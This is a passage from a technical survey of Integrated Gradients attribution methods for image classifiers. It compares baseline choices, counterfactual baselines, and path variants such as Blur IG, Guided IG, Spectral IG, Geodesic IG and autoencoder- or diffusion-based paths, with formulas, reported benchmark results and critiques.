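D_k is the number of top-ranked pixels in baseline k's map that must be masked to halve the class score. A baseline with a small D_k gets a high weight. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions sum to F(x) minus the weighted average of the baseline scores. But the weights depend on the classifier, so linearity no longer holds in general.

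With six baselines and seven networks, weighting improved the average deletion score from 0.058 to 0.043, where lower is better. Part of this improvement is expected, because the weights favour maps whose top pixels lower the score quickly when masked. Overlap with marked objects, a more independent test, rose from 0.407 to 0.455. Weighting took 3.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 for equal weights.

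Other researchers search for a suitable baseline by looking at the classifier's output, but they disagree about what that output should be:

- Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, look for a point on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours neither class. They tested this only on synthetic data.
- Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, move the photograph towards an image for which all classes are equally probable. They can also choose a different target, such as a tie between two classes.
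- Akhtar and Jalwana want almost the same output as for the photograph, with every pixel changed by at least a set amount. Completeness then makes the scores sum to nearly zero, so the map can't be read as a division of the prediction.

Specifying the output still leaves a choice, because many different images can produce it. The search procedure decides which one becomes the baseline.

### Counterfactual baselines

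A counterfactual baseline is a version of the photograph that belongs to another class. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) say it should be classified differently, look realistic and stay related to the original. Their method picks a reference photograph from another class, then changes the original step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the reference.

On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.656 when pixels were added in order of importance, compared with 0.557 for Expected Gradients and 0.476 for IG with a black baseline. When pixels were deleted instead, where lower scores are better, IG² barely beat Expected Gradients, at 0.115 against 0.116. IG² also changes the path, so these results don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

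Geiger and colleagues keep the straight path and use a generative model to turn a diseased scan into a healthy version, which serves as the baseline. They test a variational autoencoder (VAE) guided by the classifier and a diffusion model that doesn't use the classifier. The table shows the share of credit that fell outside the area marked as diseased, so lower is better.

| Map | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
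|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| IG, blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| IG, VAE counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| IG, diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Scan minus diffusion counterfactual | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| IG² | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The generated baselines did better than black on all three scan datasets, though most of the credit still fell outside the marked areas. IG² did worse than IG with a black baseline on all three, despite its success on ImageNet.

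### Does a tailored baseline assume the answer?

If we choose a baseline because its maps highlight the object, we assume that the classifier uses the object, when we wanted to use the map to find out whether it does. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after setting the brightness of each image's top-left corner according to the digit, and the network learned to rely on that corner. An edge-detection map outlines the digit and looks more convincing, but Expected Gradients correctly highlights the corner. A black baseline would miss the corner in images of the digit 0, where the corner is also black.

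Counterfactual baselines raise the same problem. Geiger and colleagues prove that a perfect counterfactual baseline gives credit only to the diseased pixels. This follows from baseline blindness, since every unchanged pixel scores zero. Suppose a classifier recognizes a disease partly by a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If the generative model removes the signs of disease from the lung but leaves the label unchanged, the label scores zero, and the map doesn't show that the classifier relies on it.

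Using the classifier to build the baseline carries another risk. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a tiny, carefully designed change to an image can reduce a class's score to zero, and that the map may then show artefacts of that change.

Geiger and colleagues reply that their diffusion model avoids this kind of circularity because it works independently of the classifier. The table also shows that IG does much more than copy the difference between the two scans, since at least 90 percent of the total difference lies outside the marked areas. These are good replies to the objection that the classifier or the generative model determines the map, but they don't solve the problem of the label.

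Their main measure can't detect that problem either, because maps score higher for agreeing with the marked areas whether or not the classifier uses those areas. They also removed all credit outside the marked areas from the black-baseline map. Tests that replace the highest-scored pixels did not favour this edited map on any of the three datasets. The classifier may use information elsewhere in the scan, or it may respond unreliably to the altered scans, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

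A better defence of counterfactual baselines is that every attribution needs a comparison, and comparing a scan with a healthy version of itself is a clear one. It suits a doctor who wants to know which signs of disease affected the prediction. A developer looking for unexpected shortcuts needs a baseline that also changes the rest of the image, so an average over training images is usually safer. Both should choose the baseline to fit their question before they look at the maps.

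## Can a path designed for images do better than a straight line?

On the straight line from a black image, the photograph's texture, outlines and background all brighten at the same relative rate. Other path methods, for example, sharpen a blurred copy or change pixels in an order that depends on the classifier. In published tests, these methods usually beat IG with a black baseline. But part of the gain comes from the change of baseline, and a path that adapts to the classifier can reduce the scores of pixels that matter.

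### Three classes of path

A path can follow the straight line at any speed without changing the scores. If γ(α) = x′ + s(α)(x − x′), where s rises from 0 to 1, the path formula gives

$$A_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,s'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,ds=\mathrm{IG}_i .$$

The speed of movement along the straight line affects only how well a limited number of steps approximates the integral. Integrated Decision Gradients also follows this line, but it gives some steps extra weight, which changes the scores.

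On a forward-only path, each pixel moves only towards its final value, though some pixels can move before others. Such a path can shift credit between pixels that change. But it doesn't remove baseline blindness, because a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the photograph never moves and so still scores zero.

On a free curve, a pixel can leave its starting value and come back, so the curve can credit pixels whose values match the baseline. For the edge detector max(0, x₁ − x₂), with a black baseline and the image (1, 0), every forward-only path gives the dark pixel a score of 0. A free curve can instead brighten the dark pixel to white, then brighten the other pixel, and finally return the dark pixel to black. The class score stays at 0 until the last stage, so the dark pixel gets the full credit of 1 and the bright pixel gets none. The amount of credit depends on the curve chosen.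 Free curves also include paths that a generative model builds to stay among realistic images.

### Blur IG

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpen it step by step. If x(u, v) is the photograph's value at position (u, v), the blurred image at scale s is

$$L_s(u,v)=\sum_{m,n}\frac{1}{\pi s}\,e^{-(m^2+n^2)/s}\;x(u-m,\,v-n).$$

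Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings, and a larger s spreads the average more widely. Blur IG integrates along this series of images, from the largest blur to none:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(u,v)=\int_{s_{\max}}^{0}\frac{\partial F(L_s)}{\partial L_s(u,v)}\;\frac{\partial L_s(u,v)}{\partial s}\;ds .$$

The path from a blurred image to the sharp one is a free curve. In a row of four pixels with brightness 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, complete blurring turns them all to 0.5. As the row sharpens, the second pixel first becomes brighter than 0.5 because of its bright neighbour, then returns to 0.5. It can therefore receive credit even though its value is the same at both ends of the path.

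Blurring follows the same equation as the spread of heat:

$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial s}=\frac14\nabla^2L_s .$$

The right-hand side is negative at a local peak of brightness and positive at a local low point, so more blur always dims peaks and brightens low points. By contrast, fading a photograph to black makes its dark spots darker, and mixing it with a noise baseline adds peaks that were never in the photograph. Xu and colleagues think such additions explain some spurious credit, as in a photograph of a starfish where IG with a noise baseline highlighted areas away from the animal.

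The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because blurring can still create a new peak. Suppose an image has one peak, a bright patch, and brightness climbs steadily to it from a dimmer patch along a thin ridge. Blurring wears down the ridge first, which can turn the dimmer patch into a second peak. The classifier can also assign a blurred image to the wrong class. Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong class that the network predicted before the path reached the right one. For lemons on the blur path, it was most often "ping-pong ball". Across 100 classes, the wrong classes on the blur path were slightly closer in meaning to the right one than those on the path from noise, with an average distance of 8.59 against 9.17 in a tree of word meanings.

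The heat equation also explains why Blur IG tends to credit outlines. A pixel changes only if it is brighter or darker than its surroundings at the current scale. Pixels at the edge of a uniform patch change from the start, but those inside it don't change until the blur is wide enough to mix in pixels from outside the patch. On a photograph of a baboon, Blur IG emphasized the shape of the head and limbs, while IG with a black baseline emphasized light areas. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also found that Blur IG's credit is concentrated along object silhouettes. A bright outline in a Blur IG map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on shape.

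One example in the paper does compare the map with the classifier's behaviour. For a carton that the network correctly classified as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while IG highlighted the top of the carton. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's attribution.

Blur IG also shows at what scale the class score rises. For a steel arch bridge, most of the rise came while the image was still quite blurred. For a Maltese dog, it came in the last stage of sharpening, probably because a network needs fine detail to tell one breed from another.

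Blur IG still requires the user to choose the largest blur, and the image blurred at that scale acts as the baseline, although Xu and colleagues say the method removes the need to choose one. In the two-pixel edge detector, blurring the image (1, 0) completely gives (1/2, 1/2), and sharpening it follows a straight line back to (1, 0). Each pixel scores 1/2, the same as in IG from mid-grey, so the improvement over IG from black comes entirely from the change of baseline.

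The same may be largely true of photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* reports that Blur IG's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.312 on ImageNet with a ResNet-18. In the paper's separate comparison of baselines, a straight line from a blurred copy of the image scored almost as high, at 0.304.

### Why Guided IG avoids large gradients

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces much of IG's noise to places where the gradient is large but almost at right angles to the path. There, the pixels' contributions cancel out and the class score stays flat. In the paper's plotted example, the class score hardly changes after the first 30 percent of the path, but the gradients stay large. They point towards images very close to the path that have much higher or much lower class scores.

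Kapishnikov and colleagues found that these gradients are correlated from step to step, so the same irrelevant pixels accumulate attribution along the path. If the gradients varied at random, they would mostly cancel.

Guided IG tries to keep the total absolute credit small:

$$\sum_i\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right|d\alpha .$$

Finding the best path would require knowing the class score for every possible image. The method instead makes a local choice at each step:

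1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add their contributions to the map.
4. Repeat until the image matches the photograph.

The path is forward-only, so black pixels still score zero with a black baseline. It needs about as many gradients as IG, but each step depends on the one before, so software cannot compute the steps for one image in parallel.

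Kapishnikov and colleagues add anchor points to stop the path from straying too far from the straight line. They divide the line into equal segments and run Guided IG on each, so the path returns to the line at every anchor. With more anchors, the map becomes more like IG's.

### Guided IG's results

Kapishnikov and colleagues had no true map to compare against, so they measured error on round trips. Each trip started at a photograph, moved through two random images and returned, and they added up each pixel's scores from the three legs. Every round trip has a reverse that cancels its scores, so each pixel's average total over all possible trips is zero. They treated any deviation from zero as error. Over 10,000 round trips on an Inception network, the mean squared error was 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ for IG and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Guided IG.

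A nonzero result isn't necessarily noise, though. For F = x₁x₂ and a trip from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and straight back to (0, 0), IG gives the two pixels −1/2 and 1/2. F is smooth, so these scores come from the interaction between the pixels. The test also favours Guided IG because it rewards small scores, and Guided IG chooses its path to keep them small.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also compared the maps with objects that people had marked. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the marked area has a higher score than a randomly chosen pixel outside it, which would be 0.5 for random scores.

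| Map, black baseline | ImageNet, Inception | Retina images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

The edge detector doesn't use the classifier at all, so it is a better baseline than 0.5 for judging the gains. On ImageNet, Guided IG beats the edge detector by about twice as much as IG does. On the 165 retina images, Guided IG did worse than the edge detector without anchors, but did best with 20 anchors. Blur IG ranks above Guided IG in other tests.

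### How a needed pixel can lose its credit

A two-pixel example shows what can go wrong without anchors. Suppose the class score is F = x₁x₂ + 0.01x₂, the baseline is black, and the image is (1, 1). The image scores 1.01, and blackening either pixel reduces the score to 0.01 or less, so both are needed for a high score.

At the baseline, the first pixel's gradient is 0 and the second's is 0.01. Guided IG therefore brightens the first pixel first. That pixel's gradient stays at 0 until it reaches full brightness, because the second pixel is still black. Then the second pixel brightens and receives all the attribution.

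| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0 | 1.01 |
| Guided IG, 1 anchor | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The score of zero is correct for this path, but a reader could easily conclude that the first pixel doesn't matter. Anchors largely fix the problem by letting the first pixel change while the second is already partly bright. Something similar might explain the retina results, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

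The example also shows how Guided IG violates linearity. For x₁x₂ alone, the gradients are equal, so both pixels move together and each scores 1/2. For 0.01x₂ alone, the scores are 0 and 0.01. Linearity requires scores of 0.50 and 0.51 for the sum, but Guided IG gives 0 and 1.01.

Whether Guided IG preserves symmetry depends on how strictly we read the axiom. IG's straight line preserves symmetry for every function. Kapishnikov and colleagues reply that other paths can preserve it for a given function, and they prove that theirs does. The proof requires interchangeable pixels to move together, so software must treat tied pixels equally. Even then, symmetry offers little protection in practice, because adding 0.01x₂ to the classifier barely changes it but breaks the tie and moves all the credit to one pixel.

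### Spectral IG

*Spectral Integrated Gradients* builds its path from the difference between the photograph and the baseline. For each colour channel, this difference is a matrix Δ with one entry per pixel. Singular value decomposition splits it into simpler patterns:

$$\Delta=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top}.$$

Each pattern multiplies a vertical profile u_k by a horizontal profile v_k, and its singular value σ_k measures its strength. Keeping only the strongest patterns gives the closest possible approximation to Δ with that number of patterns, as measured by squared error. Spectral IG adds the strong patterns first:

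$$\gamma(\alpha)=x'+\sum_k\phi_k(\alpha)\,\sigma_k u_kv_k^{\top},\qquad \phi_k(\alpha)=\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{\alpha-s_k}{\omega},\,0\right),1\right),$$

$$s_k=(1-\omega)\left(1-\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

The fraction φ_k rises from 0 to 1 as a pattern enters, and ω controls how much the patterns' entry intervals overlap. With the paper's setting of ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern enters between α = 0 and α = 0.4, a pattern half as strong enters between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest enters between 0.6 and 1. At ω = 1, all patterns enter together, which gives the straight line.

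The path is a free curve. Consider a 2 × 2 image with a black baseline, and the image that contains only its strongest pattern:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.03&0.43\\0.43&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

The black pixel brightens to 0.18 before the second pattern darkens it again, so it can receive credit despite the black baseline. The top-left pixel reaches 1.03, which is brighter than white, so Spectral IG can pass through images that no camera could produce.

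On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, Spectral IG's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.342, compared with 0.159 for IG and 0.312 for Blur IG. Spectral IG took about 16 percent longer than IG. But with the same network on photographs of pets, Blur IG did better than Spectral IG, scoring 0.546 to 0.521. As the comparison of baselines showed, Spectral IG also hardly beats a straight line when both start from a blurred photograph.

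The paper describes the path as coarse to fine, and its Fourier analysis of a photograph supports this. But the decomposition takes no account of which rows or columns are next to each other. If P shuffles the rows of Δ and Q shuffles its columns, then

$$P\Delta Q^{\top}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(Pu_k)(Qv_k)^{\top}.$$

Shuffling whole rows and columns can turn a smooth photograph into fine stripes and fragments, but it doesn't change the singular values. Spectral IG therefore introduces every pattern at the same time as before.

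A square checkerboard of single black and white pixels, with an even number of rows, is a clearer example. It is the sum of a uniform grey and an alternating pattern with equal singular values. Both enter together from the start, so the finest possible texture appears as early as the coarsest. The paper notes that the decomposition orders patterns by their share of the variance, and that the match with coarse and fine detail is an empirical fact about natural images.

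### Geodesic IG

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) argues against straight paths with a small example. A network is trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Its output is nearly flat except at the boundary between the crescents, where it changes sharply. Some straight lines from the baseline at (−0.5, −0.5) follow this boundary for much of their length. For points at the ends of these lines, IG gives one coordinate a large positive score and the other a large negative one, while nearby points with almost the same output get much smaller scores.

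Their remedy is to measure distance by the network's response. The length of a path is

$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\left|\nabla F(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\right|dt=\int_0^1\left|\frac{dF}{dt}\right|dt ,$$

and Geodesic IG integrates along a shortest path. This length counts every rise and fall in the class score, so any path on which the score only rises has the minimum length, F(x) − F(x′). For F = x₁ + x₂, every forward-only path from black to white is equally short. The definition therefore rarely picks out one path.

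The practical versions of the method weight paths in a way that narrows the choice more. When there are only a few inputs, Salek and Enguehard sample points, connect each to its neighbours and find the chain from the baseline to the input with the lowest total weight. The weight of a link is its length multiplied by the size of the gradient along it, so a path that runs along a steep boundary has a high weight even if the class score doesn't change. The path with the lowest weight tends to go around through flat areas and cross the boundary quickly.

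For photographs, the method adjusts the straight line, balancing closeness to the original line against the size of the gradient. The text describes avoiding regions where the gradient is large, but the printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would draw the path towards them.

They also propose a new axiom, which requires the absolute scores to sum to |F(x) − F(x′)|, so that positive and negative scores cannot cancel. They state a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a shortest path. The theorem fails for F = x₁ − x₂. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), every path gives scores of 1 and −0.5, whose absolute values sum to 1.5, but the class score rises by only 0.5. A good map should show that the second pixel lowers the class score.

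The crescents are still a reason to be wary of paths that run for long stretches near a decision boundary. But two inputs with the same class score can have different pixel scores. If either of two pixels is enough for a class, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same class score, though from different pixels.

On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, Salek and Enguehard found that masking the pixels that Geodesic IG ranked highest lowered the class probability more than masking the top pixels from the other methods they tested. In one example with a black baseline, Geodesic IG also gave weight to black jets that IG had scored close to zero. This is possible because the path can curve, but the jets' scores then depend on which curve the search found.

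### Paths that search for opposing classes or concentrated credit

In IG², Zhuo and Ge search for a counterfactual baseline, then integrate back along the steps of that search. Each contribution is therefore a product of two gradients, one of the class score and one of the difference between the network's representations of the current image and the reference photograph. The path can curve freely because the search steps can reverse direction.

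Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) also uses a free curve that depends on the classifier. It follows the steepest direction from the photograph to adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network predict another class. In the *Spectral Integrated Gradients* tests on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, AGI scored only 0.164, about the same as IG.

The Salient Manipulation Path (SAMP) searches for a forward-only order of changes that concentrates credit on the most important pixels. It scored 0.288 in the same test, but its maps tended to contain isolated spikes. Because SAMP favors concentrated credit, its maps may not show when a classifier uses evidence spread over a large area.

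Stick-breaking Path Integration averages the maps from many random paths to reduce their variability and make the result less dependent on any one order of changes. It builds each path from steps that are like the pieces of a broken stick. The pieces are all positive and add up to the whole, so the paths are forward-only.

### FRInGe sets the route in terms of predictions

Most path methods specify a series of images and accept whatever predictions result. FRInGe, the method of Martino and Tschiatschek, specifies the predictions and then looks for images that produce them. It begins with the photograph's class probabilities p and aims for q, in which all classes are equally probable. The intermediate targets come from the shortest route between the square roots of the two sets of probabilities on a sphere:

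$$\sqrt{p(t)}=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt p+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt q ,$$

where θ is the angle between √p and √q. With two classes and a nearly certain prediction, the halfway target is a probability of about 0.85, whereas ordinary averaging would give 0.75.

FRInGe changes the photograph step by step to follow these targets, with limits on how far the prediction and the pixels can move in one step. Many changes would produce the same prediction, including faint patterns that people can't see. To avoid such patterns, Martino and Tschiatschek penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, both in the image and in each change to it. Without the penalties, the changes were speckled and the insertion scores were lower on all six networks. The penalties make the method take account of which pixels are adjacent, but they also favour smooth changes even if the classifier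 responds to fine detail.

FRInGe's final image doesn't always give equal class probabilities, so the scores sum to the difference between the photograph's logit and that image's logit. On ResNet-18, the insertion score was 0.492 for FRInGe, 0.415 for IG and 0.563 for Blur IG. Martino and Tschiatschek note that their test removes pixels by blurring, which may favour Blur IG. FRInGe scored higher than Blur IG, 0.597 against 0.577, on a measure that also accounts for how well the size of each score matches the change in class probability. A simpler version that tracks only the chosen class against all the others is faster and raised the insertion score to 0.541.

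### Reveal-IG replaces single images with noise

In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) test how much a distant part of the path can affect a score. They move a small bump in a two-input function around a circle and record the attribution at the fixed point (1, 1). The bump stays far from this point, but IG's scores change sharply when the bump crosses the straight line from the baseline to the point. They call this effect a shadow.

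Their method, Reveal-IG, describes each pixel by a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. At the start, every mean is the average colour and the standard deviation is 1 in the network's normalized units. At the end, the mean is the photograph's value and the standard deviation is 0.25. Reveal-IG explains the expected class score over random images drawn from these distributions, and adds the effects of changing the mean and the spread:

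$$G=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\,[F(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)],\qquad A_i=\int_0^1\Big(\dot\mu_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial\mu_i}+\dot\sigma_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial\sigma_i}\Big)\,dt .$$

A dot denotes a rate of change along the path. A pixel of average colour gets no credit from the first term but can get some from the second as its value becomes more certain. The shadow of the bump shrinks but doesn't disappear.

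Murphy and Shrestha contrast this with methods that average over sampled paths. The two are closer than they suggest. Write z = μ + σε for one noisy image. Differentiating under the average turns the formula into

$$A_i=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(z)}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{dz_i}{dt}\,dt ,$$

which is an average of ordinary path attributions. If the mean and standard deviation change at constant rates, each path is a straight line from a noise image to a noisy copy of the photograph. With no noise at the end, this would be Expected Gradients with noise baselines. Other schedules can bend the paths into free curves.

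On a ResNet-50, Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by their positive scores and measured insertion minus deletion. Reveal-IG scored 0.234, Guided IG 0.104, Expected Gradients 0.086 and IG 0.076. When they ranked pixels by absolute score, Blur IG scored slightly higher than Reveal-IG, 0.199 to 0.196. Reveal-IG's large lead on positive scores suggests that it is better at separating evidence for a class from evidence against it. The noise that remains at the end of its path may contribute, since it smooths the class score as SmoothGrad does.

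Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.17 for IG. Reveal-IG's scores sum to the change in the expected class score, so they don't exactly divide up the prediction on the clean photograph. The noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in the others, and Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that this ignores correlations between pixels.

### Spatial knowledge and dependence on the classifier

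The table compares what each path adds to the information already in the gradients. The last column gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, as reported in *Spectral Integrated Gradients*.

| Method | Class of path | Does the path depend on the classifier? | Spatial knowledge in the path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | Straight line | No | None | 0.159 |
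| AGI | Free curve | Yes | None | 0.164 |
| IG² | Free curve | Yes | None | 0.182 |
| Guided IG | Forward-only | Yes | None | 0.251 |
| SAMP | Forward-only | Yes | None | 0.288 |
| Blur IG | Free curve | No | Which pixels are close together | 0.312 |
| Spectral IG | Free curve | No | Which pixels share a row or column | 0.342 |
| Geodesic IG | Free curve | Yes | None | Not tested |
| FRInGe | Free curve | Yes | Neighbouring pixels should change together | Not tested |
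| Reveal-IG | Average over noise | No | None | Not tested |

The two highest-scoring paths use the image's layout but not the classifier. This fits the idea that spatial knowledge helps, but a straight line from a blurred photograph also scores high, which shows that the baseline can supply much of that knowledge.

Paths that don't depend on the classifier have the further advantage of preserving linearity. They are also the same for every classifier, so a difference between two classifiers' maps of the same photograph comes from the classifiers, whereas with Guided IG it can also come from a difference in path.

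There are still good reasons to adapt the path. A fixed path may cross regions where the classifier behaves erratically, and credit from those regions may have little to do with the photograph. But a classifier's reliance on a pixel also produces large gradients. Guided IG cannot distinguish these from gradients caused by erratic behavior, and in the example above it avoided the only stretch of the path where the first pixel mattered.

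This risk doesn't arise for pixels whose effects are independent of other pixels, because every path between the same two images gives them the same scores. The risk is greatest for evidence that affects the output only in combination with other evidence, such as a hospital label that affects a diagnosis only when the lung also looks abnormal. A developer looking for such shortcuts should compare the adaptive map with one from a fixed path and the same baseline. If a region receives credit only in the fixed map, the developer can alter that region in the photograph to test whether the classifier uses it.

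## Does it help to keep the path among realistic images?

Few images in ImageNet resemble a photograph darkened to a tenth of its brightness, or a partly assembled image from Guided IG in which some pixels are finished and their neighbours are still black. The classifier was not trained to handle such off-distribution images, so its gradients on them may have little to do with how it recognizes ordinary photographs. Several methods use a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to keep the path closer to such images. But many of these methods also change the baseline, and when Kavak and Wachinger separated the effects of the two changes, most of the improvement came from the baseline.

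### The case for realistic paths

Lei, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Denoising Diffusion Path* that earlier methods looked for paths that avoid the noise but overlooked that it arises partly because images along the path often diverge from the training data.

The argument for keeping the path among realistic images usually rests on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that these images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all images. Almost every random choice of 150,528 pixel values looks like static. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally bright in every realistic image. If we plot the brightness of one against the other, the realistic images lie on the diagonal of a square, and a path that brightens one pixel before the other leaves that diagonal at once.

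Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) prove this for Guided IG in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*. If a surface bends no more tightly than a circle of radius τ, a step of length s between two points on the surface ends at most s²/(2τ) from the flat plane that touches the surface at the starting point. For s = 0.1 and τ = 1, that is 0.005. If the plane runs along the diagonal, brightening only one of the two pixels by 0.1 moves the image 0.07 away from the plane, so the new image can't be on the surface.

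Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, split attribution maps of handwritten digits into a part that points along the surface and a part at right angles to it. Participants who knew nothing about attribution found the part along the surface more structured. This helps explain why some maps look better, but it doesn't show that they describe the classifier better.

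No path method can keep its whole path among realistic images unless the baseline is itself realistic. The path has to start at the baseline, and a black image, for example, isn't a realistic photograph.

### Shortest paths in an autoencoder's codes

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and rebuilds the image from that code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), training also encourages codes that lie between those of real images to produce plausible images.

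Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, use a VAE to build a curved path. They encode the baseline and the photograph, connect the two codes by a curve z(t), and decode every point on the curve into an image g(z(t)). Of all such curves, Manifold IG looks for the one that minimizes

$$L=\int_0^1\left\lVert\frac{d}{dt}\,g(z(t))\right\rVert dt .$$

This is the total distance the decoded image travels in pixel space, so the method looks for the shortest route through images the decoder can produce. It then integrates the classifier's gradients along that route.

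The strongest argument for Manifold IG is that pixels in real images don't change independently. In one example, the area around a dog's nose appears first and the rest of the face forms around it. The class score rises gradually along this path, whereas on the straight line it rises early and then stays flat. Attributions along the straight line also include joint effects, and a curved path only divides them among the pixels differently, so Zaher and colleagues overstate the difference when they conclude that their method captures interactions and the straight line can't.

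In tests on photographs of pets, the largest change in the map after a small change to the photograph was 0.17 for Manifold IG and 0.87 for IG. Infidelity, the squared error when pixel scores are used to predict how the output changes, was 1.86 for Manifold IG and 7.65 for IG. Photographs were also altered so that IG's map would imitate another image's map. With a ResNet-18, the similarity between the maps before and after this attack was 0.91 for Manifold IG and 0.48 for IG.

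The attack was aimed at IG, so it is a weak test of Manifold IG, and Zaher and colleagues accept that new attacks could target their method. A bigger concern is that they trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the photographs, so the images on the path resembled the classifiers' training data by design. They also added plain black and white images to the autoencoder's training set, because it could not otherwise reproduce the baselines. Manifold IG would have neither advantage when applied to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

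### Guided paths in an autoencoder's codes

Kim and colleagues combine an autoencoder with Guided IG. Their method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG (MA-GIG), works as follows:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph.
2. Decode the current code into an image, and compute how the class score responds to each number in the code.
3. Select the numbers with the smallest responses, and move only those towards the photograph's code.
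4. Repeat, then multiply the pixel gradients at each decoded image by the change to the next image, and add up the results.

Changing one number in MA-GIG's latent code usually changes many pixels together, which avoids the half-assembled images that Guided IG produces. But like Guided IG, MA-GIG generally violates linearity.

Kim and colleagues tested it with ordinary classifiers, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. The table shows their results averaged over ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception V1. Enhanced IG, an earlier method, follows a straight line between the two codes.

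| Method | What the path changes | Avoids large gradients? | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Pixels | No | 0.195 | 0.416 | 0.250 |
| Enhanced IG | Codes | No | 0.190 | 0.395 | 0.243 |
| Manifold IG | Codes | No | 0.177 | 0.384 | 0.240 |
| Guided IG | Pixels | Yes | 0.272 | 0.426 | 0.233 |
| MA-GIG | Codes | Yes | 0.308 | 0.495 | 0.299 |

MA-GIG scored best of eight methods in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network, and it beat Guided IG in all nine. But Manifold IG did worse than IG in eight of the nine, and Enhanced IG did worse than IG in all nine. Moving the path into an autoencoder's codes therefore helped when the path was guided, but slightly hurt when it wasn't.

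The decoder may help by correcting a problem that Guided IG causes. In the two-pixel example, the straight line from black to white already runs along the diagonal, so there is nothing to correct. If so, the benefit comes from changing neighbouring pixels together, and realism itself may matter less.

Two other results fit that reading. Of the four autoencoders tried with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the one that reproduced photographs most accurately gave the lowest attribution score, 0.233, while the other three gave 0.254 to 0.264. Kim and colleagues think reconstruction accuracy matters less than how closely the autoencoder's training images resemble the photographs being explained. They also found that MA-GIG's intermediate images were perceptually closer to the photograph than Guided IG's, but closeness to one photograph is only a rough proxy for realism.

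Imperfect reconstruction can hide shortcuts that the classifier has learned. MA-GIG replaces the first and last decoded images with the real baseline and input image, so any detail that the autoencoder can't reproduce, such as small print on an X-ray, appears only in the last step. The credit for that detail then depends on a single gradient. If the class score is flat at that point, the detail gets almost no credit even if the classifier relies on it.

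*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* notes that methods of this kind also need a separately trained generative model, which adds complexity and computation. Another approach, which *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calls tangentially aligned IG, keeps the straight line and adjusts the baseline so that the map lies along the surface of realistic images.

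### Diffusion paths

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, so it can turn pure noise into a picture. The Denoising Diffusion Path method (DDPath) of Lei and colleagues uses this process to produce the path's intermediate images, which have less and less noise. This is appealing because the model has learned what photographs look like at every level of noise.

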